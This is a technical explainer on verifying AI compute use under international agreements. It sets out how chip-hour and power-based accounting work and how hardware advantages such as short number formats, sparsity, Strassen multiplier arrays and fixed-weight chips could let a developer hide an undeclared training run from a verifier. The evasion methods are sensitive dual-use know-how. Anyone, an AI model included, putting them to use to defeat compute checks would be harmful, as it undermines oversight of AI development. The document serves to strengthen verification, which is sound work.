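# Detecting and bounding hardware efficiency advantages in AI compute verification

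## What compute accounting assumes about a chip

In compute verification, an outside party checks how much computation an AI developer's chips have performed and for what purpose. Developers train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips over months. That many chips take up far more room than a dataset or an algorithm, which makes hardware a natural place to check whether a company or a state keeps to a limit on AI. The party under inspection is the *prover* and the inspector is the *verifier*, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security.

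The prover reports which models its chips trained, with what data and code, and which requests those models answered. Computation that appears in the report is *declared work*, and everything else is *undeclared work*. The verifier then has to check that the declarations are true, complete and within the rules. They could be incomplete because the prover has a hidden data centre, or because it runs extra work in a data centre the verifier knows about. *Compute accounting* deals with the second case. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips there did, or could have done, subtracts the amount that the declared work accounts for, and asks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. A remainder close to zero would rule out a large secret training run at that site without the verifier having to look for the run itself.

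No agreement or law in force appears to use accounting of this kind. The nearest rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Developers estimate their training compute themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight schemes for international agreements, most of which go further by including some outside check on what chips are doing. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have its parties accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage.

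### Operations, peak rates and utilisation

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. AI chips mostly perform the two together as a multiply-add, which counts as two operations. For floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation), the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The *number format* is how the chip stores and multiplies numbers. Training commonly uses 16-bit floating point (fp16), while 8-bit integers (int8) are less precise but take fewer hardware resources to store and multiply.

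A chip's *peak rate* is the most operations it can execute per second, and it depends on the number format. For Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists published peaks of 19.5 trillion operations per second in 32-bit floating point on the general-purpose cores, 312 trillion in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8. A verifier who cites a peak rate for the A100 without naming the format could be wrong by a factor of about thirty.

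Chips also spend much of their time below the peak, for instance while they wait for data from memory. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that a chip achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software, and is commonly about 50% in training.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives developers a formula that ties these quantities together:

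$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak rate of one chip and $U$ the average utilisation. $U$ is the uncertain term, as one of the Commission's worked examples shows. The example multiplies 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a figure from a model's documentation, by a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, which gives $6.5\times10^{23}$ operations. If the developer had achieved 35%, the same chip-hours would have given about $4.6\times10^{23}$. The guidelines accept an error of 30% in the developer's estimate. A regulator who trusts the developer can probably accept that too, but a verifier who suspects the prover would be leaving room for a hidden run almost a third the size of the declared one.

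There is a further complication, which is that people count operations in two ways. Training runs data forward through a model and then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again. *Model operations* count each required step once. *Hardware operations* count everything the chip executes, repeats included. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who claims a training run of $10^{25}$ operations while the chips in fact executed $1.5\times10^{25}$. Nobody has lied in this case; the two figures measure different things. (The Commission lets developers leave such recomputation out.)

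Utilisation can therefore also be measured in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is model operations as a share of the operations the chips could have executed at peak, and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is hardware operations as a share of that same peak. In the example just given, HFU is 1.5 times MFU. During inference (running a finished model to answer requests), steps don't need to be repeated, so the two are normally equal.

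It helps to have one machine in mind for all of this. The example cluster, here and in later sections, consists of 10,000 A100 chips that run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At the fp16 peak it could execute

$$10{,}000 \times 2{,}592{,}000\ \text{s} \times 312\times10^{12}\ \text{per second} \approx 8.1\times10^{24}$$

operations. In int8 the ceiling is twice as high, about $1.6\times10^{25}$. The Commission's guidelines count operations in every format equally, so the cluster's monthly ceiling lies below the AI Act's threshold in one format and above it in the other.

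### Three ways to do the accounting

If a verifier could read the number of executed operations from a trusted counter, it could account for compute by subtraction. But existing counters are inside the prover's own chips, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant read-outs and attested firmware needed to trust them do not yet exist. Baker and colleagues therefore set out three methods that a verifier could use with sensors outside the chip. Each method combines an observation with an assumption.

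#### Counting chip-hours

The verifier counts the hours during which chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers. It then works out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared model operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{MFU}}$$

The verifier observes the chip-hours and can audit the prover's code and data, which determine the declared model operations. It has to assume the MFU, and also the peak rate if it has not examined the chip (a later section covers how to establish both). A cautious verifier assumes high values for both, because a faster chip would have finished the declared work sooner, leaving more of the observed hours unexplained.

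Suppose the prover declares $3.2\times10^{24}$ model operations on the example cluster, and the verifier assumes an MFU of 40%. The formula gives 7.2 million chip-hours, which is the whole month, and the accounts balance. Now suppose the prover in fact reaches 55%. The declared work took only 5.2 million chip-hours. The share of chip-hours with no declared work behind it is

$$1 - \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 27\%,$$

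which amounts to some 2,700 chips free for the entire month. At the same 55% they could perform another $1.2\times10^{24}$ operations, more than a third of the declared total.

Assuming 55% utilisation for everybody would not solve the verifier's problem, because an honest prover who reaches only 40% could then explain only 73% of its chip-hours, and the other 27% would look exactly like cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice, without a large margin on top, and helping honest provers to reach it, perhaps with compensation for any expertise shared. This narrows the problem for ordinary chips but does little about a chip that exceeds what the verifier believes is achievable.

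#### Inferring hardware operations

Here the verifier tries to estimate the operations themselves, from physical measurements such as power draw. If $P(t)$ is the power in watts and $\varepsilon(t)$ the number of operations the chip performs per joule, then over a period from $t_a$ to $t_b$

$$\text{hardware operations} = \int_{t_a}^{t_b} P(t)\,\varepsilon(t)\,dt.$$

Against this total the verifier sets

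$$\text{hardware operations explained} = \text{declared model operations} \times \frac{\text{HFU}}{\text{MFU}}.$$

The verifier observes the power but assumes the number of operations per joule. Baker and colleagues list many factors that affect operations per joule, including the number format, the values of the numbers, memory traffic, clock speed and the manufacturing process. The verifier can measure operations per joule on its own chips, but this helps only to the extent that the prover's chips behave the same way.

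The verifier allows for repeated work by assuming a ratio of HFU to MFU, and a low ratio is the cautious choice. At a ratio of 1, recomputation is not counted, so an honest developer who executed $1.5\times10^{25}$ operations for a declared $10^{25}$ would have a third of the total unexplained. Alternatively, the agreement could cap the ratio, though a cap of 1 would make training substantially less efficient. Baker and colleagues note that assuming the best possible MFU is inconsistent with assuming that MFU equals HFU, so the verifier cannot simply combine the most cautious settings of both methods for training.

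Even when the figures for every chip are correct, a prover can hide work if the verifier lets it choose among them. Baker and colleagues describe two servers with opposite strengths. Given the same measurements, the first could have done 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and the second 200 of A or 100 of B. A prover can claim 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, while running 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. This hides 100 operations of each workload. Baker and colleagues propose accepting only combinations that use the servers approximately efficiently, which a prover with nothing to hide would want to do anyway.

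#### Matching physical signatures

A workload leaves a pattern in a chip's power draw over time and in the flow of data in and out. The verifier can record or model the pattern that the declared work should produce, and then credit only those chip-hours that show it:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \text{chip-hours with the expected signature}$$

The verifier observes the signature but assumes that an hour with the right signature contains an hour's worth of declared work and nothing more. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that a prover could condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and leave open whether this is feasible. A later section covers re-execution and how well matching works in practice.

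### What a better chip does to the sums

A *hardware efficiency advantage* is the factor by which the prover's chip outperforms the verifier's assumption. It can take three forms.

The chip may execute more operations per second than the verifier assumes. In the chip-hour method, this inflates the credit just as higher utilisation does in the earlier example, because the verifier's formula uses only the product of peak rate and MFU. In general, if a chip does $g$ times as much declared work per hour as the verifier assumes, a share of $1 - 1/g$ of the credited chip-hours is left free. The rise in utilisation from 40% to 55% corresponds to $g = 1.375$. A $g$ of 2 frees half of the credited chip-hours, and a $g$ of 10 frees 90% of them.

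The chip may use fewer joules per operation than the verifier assumes. A verifier who infers operations from power would then undercount them, because a power meter measures only the product of operations per second and energy per operation. If the verifier infers $3.2\times10^{24}$ operations on the example cluster but each operation used half the assumed energy, the chips executed about $6.5\times10^{24}$. That is 80% of the fp16 peak, so the extra work would still fit in the month. A much larger energy advantage would not help the prover further in fp16 unless the chips were also faster than their published peak.

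A chip may also need fewer operations for each unit of work that the verifier credits. Suppose the verifier allows 1.5 hardware operations per model operation because ordinary chips recompute, but the prover has enough memory to avoid recomputation. If the prover declares $2\times10^{24}$ model operations, the verifier credits it with $3\times10^{24}$ hardware operations. The declared work used only $2\times10^{24}$, so the prover could hide another $10^{24}$ operations of undeclared work. Under chip-hour accounting, the same saving would appear as a higher MFU than the verifier expected.

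These advantages can multiply. A chip that is 1.375 times as fast as assumed and needs only two thirds of the assumed operations per unit of work finishes the declared work in a little under half the assumed time.

### Why an audit can pass all the same

Several *protocol-level audits* have been proposed, which check declared work by examining declarations, code, outputs or proofs. In *re-execution*, the verifier reruns random samples of the declared work on hardware it trusts and compares the results. The verifier can also read the code, or check a cryptographic proof that a given computation produced a given output. All of these audits take the chip's speed and energy use as given, so they don't test whether the chip is more efficient than assumed.

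The prover with the 55% utilisation could declare its training run truthfully and still spend the other 27% of its chips' hours on a second model that appears in none of the audited records. Re-execution from one saved checkpoint would reproduce the next, and a proof of the training would verify, because the prover did train the first model as declared. The code would contain no padding, and the data would be what the prover says they are. An audit of the declared run would find nothing wrong and would not cover the second model.

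Kimpson and colleagues set out this reasoning in their analysis of power measurements. They assume the verifier can confirm, by re-execution or proofs, that the declared work ran. This establishes the minimum amount of computation the chips did. The maximum has to be established another way, and it depends on the hardware.

A prover with better chips does not need to inflate its declared work, so this case differs from frauds that an audit might catch. Baker and colleagues discuss three ways a prover could inflate that work: claiming the same job more often than it ran it, submitting code with useless steps that it never executed, or declaring inference whose outputs it could predict without running the full model. All three leave traces in what the prover submits. The verifier can search for duplicates, inspect the code for dead computation (the hardest of the three, according to Baker and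 colleagues), and demand that the model's intermediate results be reproducible.

The audits also depend on the accounting. Forging a training record takes computation, and Baker and colleagues count the limit that accounting places on spare compute among the defences against forgery. A verifier who underestimates what the prover's chips can do will therefore overestimate that defence, and may trust the declarations more than they deserve.

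## Listing the design features that can give an advantage

An audit of declared work will not reveal that a chip is faster than the verifier thinks, so the verifier has to start by listing the hardware features that could make it faster. Each feature distorts the verifier's count of time, energy or operations, and some distort more than one.

Most published figures for these features come from the chips' makers. This is less of a problem for chips on open sale, because the maker wants the peak rate to look high, and a verifier setting a ceiling would rather have a figure that is too high than too low. A prover that designs its own chips also writes their data sheets, and it gains from understating the peak rate.

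### Number formats

A circuit that multiplies short numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies long ones. The hardware in an integer multiplier typically grows with the square of the width of its inputs (Pogue and Nicolici, 2025, *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*). Halving the width therefore makes room for up to four multipliers in place of one and halves the memory traffic for each number.

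The table below combines NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 with its specifications for Rubin, the generation now entering data centres. The int8 figure for Rubin comes from Tom's Hardware. All rates are per chip, in trillions of operations per second, and exclude the sparsity feature described later.

| Format | A100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 19.5 | 130 |
| tf32 (fp32 data with shortened fractions) | 156 | 2,000 |
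| fp16 and bf16 | 312 | 4,000 |
| int8 | 624 | 250 |
| fp8 (8-bit floating point) | none | 17,500 |
| 4-bit (int4 on the A100, NVFP4 on Rubin) | 1,248 | 35,000 |

The fastest row is 64 times as fast as the slowest on the A100 and about 270 times as fast on Rubin. For accounting, the more important gap is between the format of the declared work and the fastest format available for hidden work, since a prover can use different formats for the two. Kimpson and colleagues call this gap the capacity ratio. For work declared in fp16, the ratio on the A100 is 2 if the hidden work runs in int8 and 4 if it runs in int4. On Rubin it is 8.75 if the hidden work runs in NVFP4. If a verifier tolerates 5% unexplained time on a Rubin cluster, a prover could use that time to run as many operations in NVFP4 as 44% of the cluster's whole fp16 capacity.

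A 4-bit operation is worth less than a 16-bit one, but how much less depends on the job. NVIDIA publishes the 35,000 figure as a rate for training, so a verifier can't assume that 4-bit arithmetic is useful only for running finished models. Short formats also use less energy per operation (Kimpson and colleagues measured a 13.5-fold difference between fp32 and int8 on the A100), so they distort the energy count as well as the time count.

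The int8 row shows that extrapolating from one chip generation to another can produce large errors. The A100 runs int8 at twice its fp16 rate. A verifier who assumed the same ratio for Rubin would estimate its int8 peak at 8,000 trillion operations per second, which is 32 times too high. NVIDIA has moved Rubin's 8-bit capacity almost entirely to floating point.

Software can also raise a chip's peak throughput after manufacture. Wccftech lists Rubin at 400 trillion operations per second for fp32 matrix multiplication and 200 trillion for fp64, about three and six times the plain fp32 and fp64 peaks of 130 and 33 trillion. An NVIDIA footnote quoted by the blogger k-farruh attributes such figures to emulation on the chip's matrix units, in which software splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies those at the faster rate and combines the results. The fp64 gain matters little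 for AI verification because AI developers have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, but a verifier who treated the plain peaks as ceilings would still be wrong.

### Sparse matrices

Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to a result, so a chip that recognises zeros in advance can skip those multiplications. NVIDIA's chips do this when the zeros follow the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The chip stores the other two, with a short index of their positions, and multiplies only those two values.

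According to NVIDIA, this doubles the throughput of the A100's matrix units, from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second in fp16 and from 624 to 1,248 trillion in int8. A footnote calls the doubled figures "effective" rates, which count skipped multiplications as if the chip had executed them. A verifier therefore has to count operations the same way in the declared work and in the chip's throughput. If the declared work includes every multiplication in the matrix but the chip skipped half, half of the credited operations never took place, and the chip can use the time and energy credited to them for other work. If the verifier assumes the dense rate for work that ran sparse, the same error appears in the chip-hours.

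The published gain from sparsity is smaller on Rubin, where the 4-bit peak rises from 35,000 trillion to 50,000 trillion operations per second, a factor of 1.43. On the A100, the zeros are usually in the model's weights, because the developer has removed the less important ones, and a verifier who holds the weights can see them. On Rubin, NVIDIA also describes using sparsity inside attention, the step in which a language model compares each piece of text with the others. The chip computes the comparison scores in full, compresses them to the 2:4 pattern, and runs the next two steps only on the remaining values. The output has the ordinary dense form, so a verifier may find no sign in the stored weights or the surrounding program that the chip skipped anything.

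All of these factors are the manufacturer's peak figures, and the saving over a whole job is smaller because only part of a job can be sparse. If the second attention multiplication takes 20% of the running time, doubling its speed saves 10% of the total.

### On-chip memory and data reuse

Accessing external memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as accessing memory on the chip, according to figures cited by Kimpson and colleagues. This difference matters less when the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations on $2n^2$ inputs, or $n$ operations per input. With matrices thousands of elements wide, as in most training, fetching adds almost no energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation in a large multiplication on an A100 differed by only 4% between data held in the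 chip's cache and data streamed through it.

Text generation is a different matter. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory reads 2.039 trillion bytes per second. In fp16 a weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiply-add, which is two operations, so a chip that serves a single request performs one operation per byte:

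$$\frac{2.039\times10^{12}}{312\times10^{12}} \approx 0.65\%\ \text{of peak.}$$

A rival chip with the same arithmetic units and enough on-chip memory to hold the whole model could be up to 150 times as fast at this job. The operator of the A100 can close most of that gap by serving about 150 requests together, so that each weight is used for about 150 requests each time it is read. In practice the gain from batching is lower, because each conversation also needs its own memory. A large on-chip memory therefore gives a big advantage for answering a few users quickly, but only a small one to a prover generating text in bulk, for instance to train another model.

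For Rubin, the same calculation in fp8 gives about 460 requests with the memory bandwidth on NVIDIA's product page (19.2 trillion bytes per second) and about 400 with the 15% higher figure in its architecture post (22 trillion).

A larger memory can also make the count of operations misleading by removing the need for recomputation, which accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the earlier example.

The arrangement of the multipliers also affects reuse. Many AI chips contain *systolic arrays*, grids of multipliers that pass numbers from neighbour to neighbour, so that one fetch serves a whole row. Raja (2024), in *Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks*, simulated three ways of feeding such a grid. For a 5 × 5 matrix multiplied by a 5 × 500 one, Raja's formulas give 25 multipliers running for 513 clock cycles in the best arrangement and 2,500 multipliers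 running for the same time in the other two, a hundredfold difference in energy. But the formulas leave out memory and assume that every multiplier draws full power even when idle. The difference shows how much a bad arrangement wastes. An ordinary chip already avoids most of that waste, so a verifier shouldn't enter a factor close to 100 in the inventory.

### Disabled units and conservative ratings

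Chipmakers put more arithmetic units on a die than the finished product uses, because manufacturing defects ruin some of them. The A100's die has 128 processor blocks, but only 108 are enabled in the product. With all 128 running at the same clock speed, the chip would be 18.5% faster than its data sheet implies. Many dies have defective blocks and could not reach that speed, but a prover with influence over the factory could keep the perfect ones for itself. How hard it is to turn a block back on depends on whether the maker disabled it by physically altering the chip or through firmware, which the owner may be able to replace.

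The published rate also assumes a particular clock speed. NVIDIA calculates the A100's peak rates at the chip's boost clock, so running a chip 10% faster than that raises its peak by 10%. Raising the clock usually requires a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so a power meter might detect the faster clock.

A data sheet can also list separate circuits on one chip as if only one could run at a time. The A100's data sheet lists a peak of 312 trillion fp16 operations per second for its matrix units and 78 trillion for its general-purpose cores. If both could run at full speed together, the total would be 25% above the matrix units' peak. They share power and data paths, so the full 25% gain is unlikely, but the verifier shouldn't assume that there is no gain.

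All three make a count of time misleading. Declarations and program code contain nothing about disabled blocks, so finding them requires physical inspection, which the next section covers.

### Multiplier arrays for Strassen's algorithm

The features so far change how fast or how cheaply a chip multiplies. Strassen's algorithm, from 1969, reduces the number of multiplications. Divide each of two matrices $A$ and $B$ into four blocks. The standard method obtains the product $C$ from eight block multiplications and four block additions. Strassen's method uses seven multiplications:

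$$\begin{aligned}
M_1 &= (A_{11}+A_{22})(B_{11}+B_{22}) & M_2 &= (A_{21}+A_{22})B_{11}\\
M_3 &= A_{11}(B_{12}-B_{22}) & M_4 &= A_{22}(B_{21}-B_{11})\\
M_5 &= (A_{11}+A_{12})B_{22} & M_6 &= (A_{21}-A_{11})(B_{11}+B_{12})\\
M_7 &= (A_{12}-A_{22})(B_{21}+B_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

The four blocks of the result are then sums of these products. For example, $C_{12} = M_3 + M_5$, because the two terms in $A_{11}B_{22}$ cancel. The method needs 18 block additions, but these take little computation compared with the multiplications once the blocks are large. One can also apply the method again inside each of the seven products.

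An auditor who credits the standard number of operations therefore credits too many. With $r$ levels of the algorithm, the over-credit is

$$\frac{\text{operations credited}}{\text{operations executed}} = \left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^r,$$

which is $8/7 \approx 1.14$ for one level and $64/49 \approx 1.31$ for two. On the example cluster, with $3.2\times10^{24}$ declared operations, one level would leave room for $4.0\times10^{23}$ undeclared operations and two levels for $7.5\times10^{23}$, or 23% of the declared total. The two methods give the same answer apart from rounding, so a correct output is no evidence that the chip used the standard one.

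Ordinary processors have trouble achieving this saving because they have to write the intermediate sums to memory and read them back. By operation count alone, one level should give a gain for matrices 16 elements wide. Pogue and Nicolici list earlier implementations on ordinary processors that began to gain only at widths between about 900 and 20,000. Their own design performs the additions as the data stream into the multipliers, so the sums don't have to be stored in memory. They laid it out on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after purchase. For the same work per clock cycle, one level reduced the number of multiplier blocks from 1,024 to 896 and two levels from 1,152 to 882, which is the full theoretical saving. The clock ran slower, though, so work per second for each block rose by only 9% with one level and 22% with two.

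A custom chip might gain less than that in integer arithmetic. Adding two numbers before multiplying them makes the inputs one bit wider per level. This FPGA's multipliers have spare bits to hold the wider inputs, but a chip designer who makes each multiplier just wide enough would have to enlarge it. If size grows with the square of the width, going from 8 to 9 bits makes each multiplier 27% larger, and seven of those take up more area than the eight they replace. At 16 bits, the two take up about the same area. Floating-point designs are more likely to have the advantage because they can round the sums instead of widening them, though they lose some accuracy.

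Pogue and Nicolici also test a related trick that saves more. It rests on the identity

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2.$$

The right-hand side seems to have more multiplications, but $a_1a_2$ depends only on the first matrix and $b_1b_2$ only on the second, so the chip can compute each once and use it many times. This nearly halves the number of multiplications. A conventional array performs at most one useful multiplication per multiplier per clock cycle. In their estimates for image-recognition networks, which come from a model that they checked against a smaller working board, arrays with this trick reach 1.5 to 1.7, and arrays that combine it with two levels of Strassen reach 1.8 to 1.9. An inspector who counted the multipliers under a microscope and multiplied by the clock speed would credit such a chip with little more than half its true capacity. (Bitcoin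 miners have used a saving in the same spirit, known as AsicBoost.)

A prover can gain part of the advantage without special hardware. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (Dayton and Baker, 2026) describes a method that applies the algorithm again to only four of its seven products, which keeps the memory requirement constant for any number of levels. If $c$ is the amount of computation relative to the standard method, then with many levels $c = (4c+3)/8$, which gives $c = 3/4$. At three levels the formula predicts 78%, and in tests on a single processor thread the program took 80% as long as a standard library. The tests don't show whether it would do as well on an AI chip running thousands of threads, but a verifier should allow for a speedup factor between 1 and 1.3 even if the prover's chips are ordinary.

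### Chips built for one model

A general-purpose AI chip uses some of its area and energy for things that a given model doesn't need, such as scheduling instructions, supporting unused number formats, and handling matrices of any shape. If a chip only needs to run one architecture, such as the transformer that underlies today's language models, its designer can leave out much of this and fill the space with multipliers.

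A designer can go further and build the weights of one finished model into the circuit. The chip then never fetches weights, and it hardly needs multipliers, because multiplying by a number known in advance is much easier than multiplying by an arbitrary one. To multiply by 4, the circuit shifts the input two places, which takes only wires. To multiply by 5, it adds the input to the shifted copy. Of the sixteen values a signed 4-bit integer can take, zero needs no circuit, seven (1, 2, 4, −1, −2, −4 and −8) need at most a shift and a change of sign, and the other eight need one addition or subtraction.

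All three counts are misleading for such a chip, but its advantage can't be expressed as a single factor. The calculation for on-chip memory suggests that avoiding fetching makes the chip up to 150 times as fast as an A100 that serves one request at a time, but not much faster than an A100 with a full batch. The simpler arithmetic adds a further gain. Manufacturers' figures for specialised inference hardware are hard to use as evidence. NVIDIA, for example, sells Groq 3 LPX racks to run alongside Rubin, and advertises up to 35 times higher throughput per megawatt for the combination on models with a trillion parameters. It labels this figure as projected performance, and a verifier can't tell from it how much of the gain is due to the chip and how much to the chosen workload.

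Fixed weights also limit what a prover can do with the advantage, because the chip can't train a model or run a different one. The prover can still cheat by secretly substituting these chips for ordinary ones. It declares that thousands of ordinary chips spent the month answering requests, answers them with a few fixed-weight chips instead, and trains an undeclared model on the ordinary chips. The declared requests and outputs would all be genuine. To guard against this, the verifier has to inventory every device at the site that can run a model, however unlike an AI chip it looks.

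### Analogue and physics-based chips

An analogue circuit can represent numbers directly as voltages and currents, whereas a digital circuit represents them as patterns of ones and zeros. The current through a resistor is the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 adjustable resistors can therefore carry out a million multiply-adds in one step.

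*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche et al., 2025) describes a broader family of chips that use a circuit's natural behaviour to do part of the calculation. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one application.) Conventional chips are designed to keep memory separate from arithmetic, send signals in one direction, give the same output every time and synchronise their operations with a clock. Each of these constraints takes time or energy to enforce, and physics-based chips give up at least some of them. A multiplication that takes tens or hundreds of transistors in a conventional chip may need only a handful of components in a physics-based one.

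Aifer and colleagues report a machine that solved a certain type of optimisation problem over 1,000 times faster than conventional processors, another that used 10 to 100 times less energy, and a potential millionfold energy saving from networks of self-adjusting resistors. Several of them work at Normal Computing, a company that develops such chips, and they argue for the approach in the article. They also acknowledge that the thousandfold speed-up was for a problem with 1,440 variables, and that on larger problems such prototypes often lose their advantage because of the time needed to move data on and off the chip. The speed and energy comparisons are with general-purpose processors, which are far slower than AI chips at AI work, and none involves a large language model. A verifier has little reason today to assume that a prover is secretly training a large language model on analogue hardware,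 but an agreement meant to last ten years should probably include a procedure for that possibility.

Amdahl's law bounds the advantage without requiring an understanding of the device. If a special chip can accelerate only a fraction $x$ of a program's running time, the whole program can speed up by at most a factor of $1/(1-x)$. For example, if matrix multiplication takes 80% of the time and the analogue part makes it instantaneous, the program runs five times as fast. The bound holds only for a given program, and a prover could redesign its algorithms to make $x$ larger, as Aifer and colleagues encourage developers to do.

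The number of operations a physics-based chip is said to perform, or to be equivalent to, depends on the level of detail at which the chip is described. Aifer and colleagues give the example of the simplest logic gate, which turns a one into a zero and the reverse. Treated as a gate, it performs one operation per clock cycle. Simulating its voltages over the same cycle may take millions of floating-point operations, and simulating each transistor in detail may take billions or trillions. They add that a system that takes many operations to simulate cannot necessarily do useful calculations of that size.

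Some of the features above already make the word "operation" ambiguous. NVIDIA's sparse rates include multiplications that the chip skips, arrays built for Strassen's algorithm exceed one multiplication per multiplier per cycle, and a fixed-weight chip multiplies through its wiring. In these cases, *hardware operations* is a poor measure of what the prover gained, but *model operations* still has a clear meaning because it refers to the declared program rather than the circuit. The same is true of an analogue chip that runs a digitally defined model. The verifier can count the operations that a conventional chip would need for the same outputs, and rate the device by how many outputs it produces per hour.

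This fails when the prover trains a network directly in the physics of a device, by adjusting its voltages or conductances until it gives the right answers. No digital program defines what such a network computes, and a simulation of the device generally doesn't match it closely enough to serve as that definition. The parties could agree not to credit any declared work to such chips, which would give their owner an incentive to declare work only on hardware whose operations both sides know how to count. The agreement would still need some other limit on the chips themselves.

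### The inventory

A verifier can't multiply all of these factors together. Some do combine, as when moving from fp16 to NVFP4 with sparsity raises Rubin's published peak by a factor of 12.5. Others reduce each other's benefit, as Strassen's algorithm and short integer formats do. NVIDIA also projects that Rubin will train certain models with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation, but whole-system comparisons like this already include the gains from several rows of the table, so multiplying by them as well would count the same improvements twice.

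| Feature | Size of effect | Count misled | Fixed at manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short number formats | Against fp16: 2 (int8) or 4 (int4) on the A100, 8.75 (NVFP4) on Rubin; maker's peaks | Time, energy | Supported formats yes; choice of format no |
| Emulation of long formats | About 3 (fp32) and 6 (fp64) on Rubin; maker's peaks | Time | No |
| 2:4 sparsity | Up to 2 on the A100, 1.43 on Rubin in 4-bit; maker's peaks | Operations, time, energy | Circuit yes; use no |
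| On-chip memory | Energy: 1.04 in large multiplications, measured. Time: up to about 150 for single requests, calculated | Time, energy; operations if it avoids recomputation | Yes |
| Disabled processor blocks | Up to 1.19 on the A100, calculated | Time | Blocks yes; their disabling not always |
| Clock above the rated speed | In proportion to the clock | Time | No |
| Strassen multiplier array | 8/7 for one level, 64/49 for two; 1.09 and 1.22 in work per second on an FPGA | Operations; time if the verifier counts multipliers | Yes, except on an FPGA |
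| Fast inner products with Strassen | 1.8 to 1.9 multiplications per multiplier and cycle, estimated by the designers | Operations; time if the verifier counts multipliers | Yes, except on an FPGA |
| Strassen in software | 1.25, measured on one processor thread | Operations, time | No |
| Chip for one architecture or model | No general figure; depends on the model and batch size | Time, energy, operations | Yes |
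| Physics-based chip | 10 to 1,000 claimed on small problems against general-purpose processors | Time, energy; hardware operations lose their meaning | Mostly; some are adjustable |

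## Establishing the most a chip can do

To turn the inventory into a ceiling for the chips at a site, the verifier needs a peak rate that doesn't depend on the prover's word. It can't simply take the vendor's word either because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the vendor could be colluding with the prover, especially if both are from the same country.

Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, calculate a chip's theoretical peak from three numbers:

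$$\text{peak rate} = \text{processor blocks} \times \text{operations per block per cycle} \times \text{clock speed}$$

For the A100 in fp16, the peak is 108 processor cores (streaming multiprocessors) × 2,048 operations per core per cycle × 1.41 billion cycles per second, or about 312 trillion operations per second. A vendor could understate any of these three numbers. The checks below start with the easiest.

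### Data sheets

Reading a data sheet takes little effort and requires no sample of chips. For a chip on open sale, the data sheet gives a reasonable starting figure, but it omits anything the maker chose not to publish and anything the prover changed afterwards.

Data sheets can also be a poor guide to performance even when nobody is cheating. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated several AI chips against NVIDIA's H100, once from data sheets and once with an empirical calibration. The two ratings differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B, with the calibrated rating higher for one chip and lower for the other. This is weak evidence about peak rates, because each rating combines five properties of the chip and outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated values from the data sheets. But it suggests that a verifier shouldn't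 treat a data sheet as an upper limit on performance.

### Comparison with a known chip

The verifier can run the same programs on the prover's chip and on a reference chip it already knows. If the prover's chip model is on open sale, the verifier can buy a few from sellers the prover doesn't control, which costs little more than the chips themselves. The comparison would show if the prover's chips differ from those everyone else gets, but it would miss hidden capacity that the vendor built into every chip, because the reference chips would have it too.

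The verifier cannot buy a copy of a chip that only the prover uses, but it can still compare the chip with others by size. US export rules take a similar approach to chips from designers the government has not approved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires the factory to presume that an advanced chip from such a designer is powerful enough to need a licence. One way to rebut this presumption is for the factory or an approved packaging company to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory may estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. This estimate may be far too high, but if it is below the limit, the true number must be too.

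A verifier could also estimate a chip's peak speed from its transistor count. NVIDIA's B200 has 208 billion transistors, and the figures in Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran imply a theoretical fp16 peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second, or about 9.6 trillion per billion transistors. An unknown chip with 50 billion transistors from a similar process would then reach about 480 trillion operations per second if its designers were as good as NVIDIA's. This is a rough estimate and not a firm limit, because a chip built for a single model could exceed it by leaving out general-purpose circuitry.

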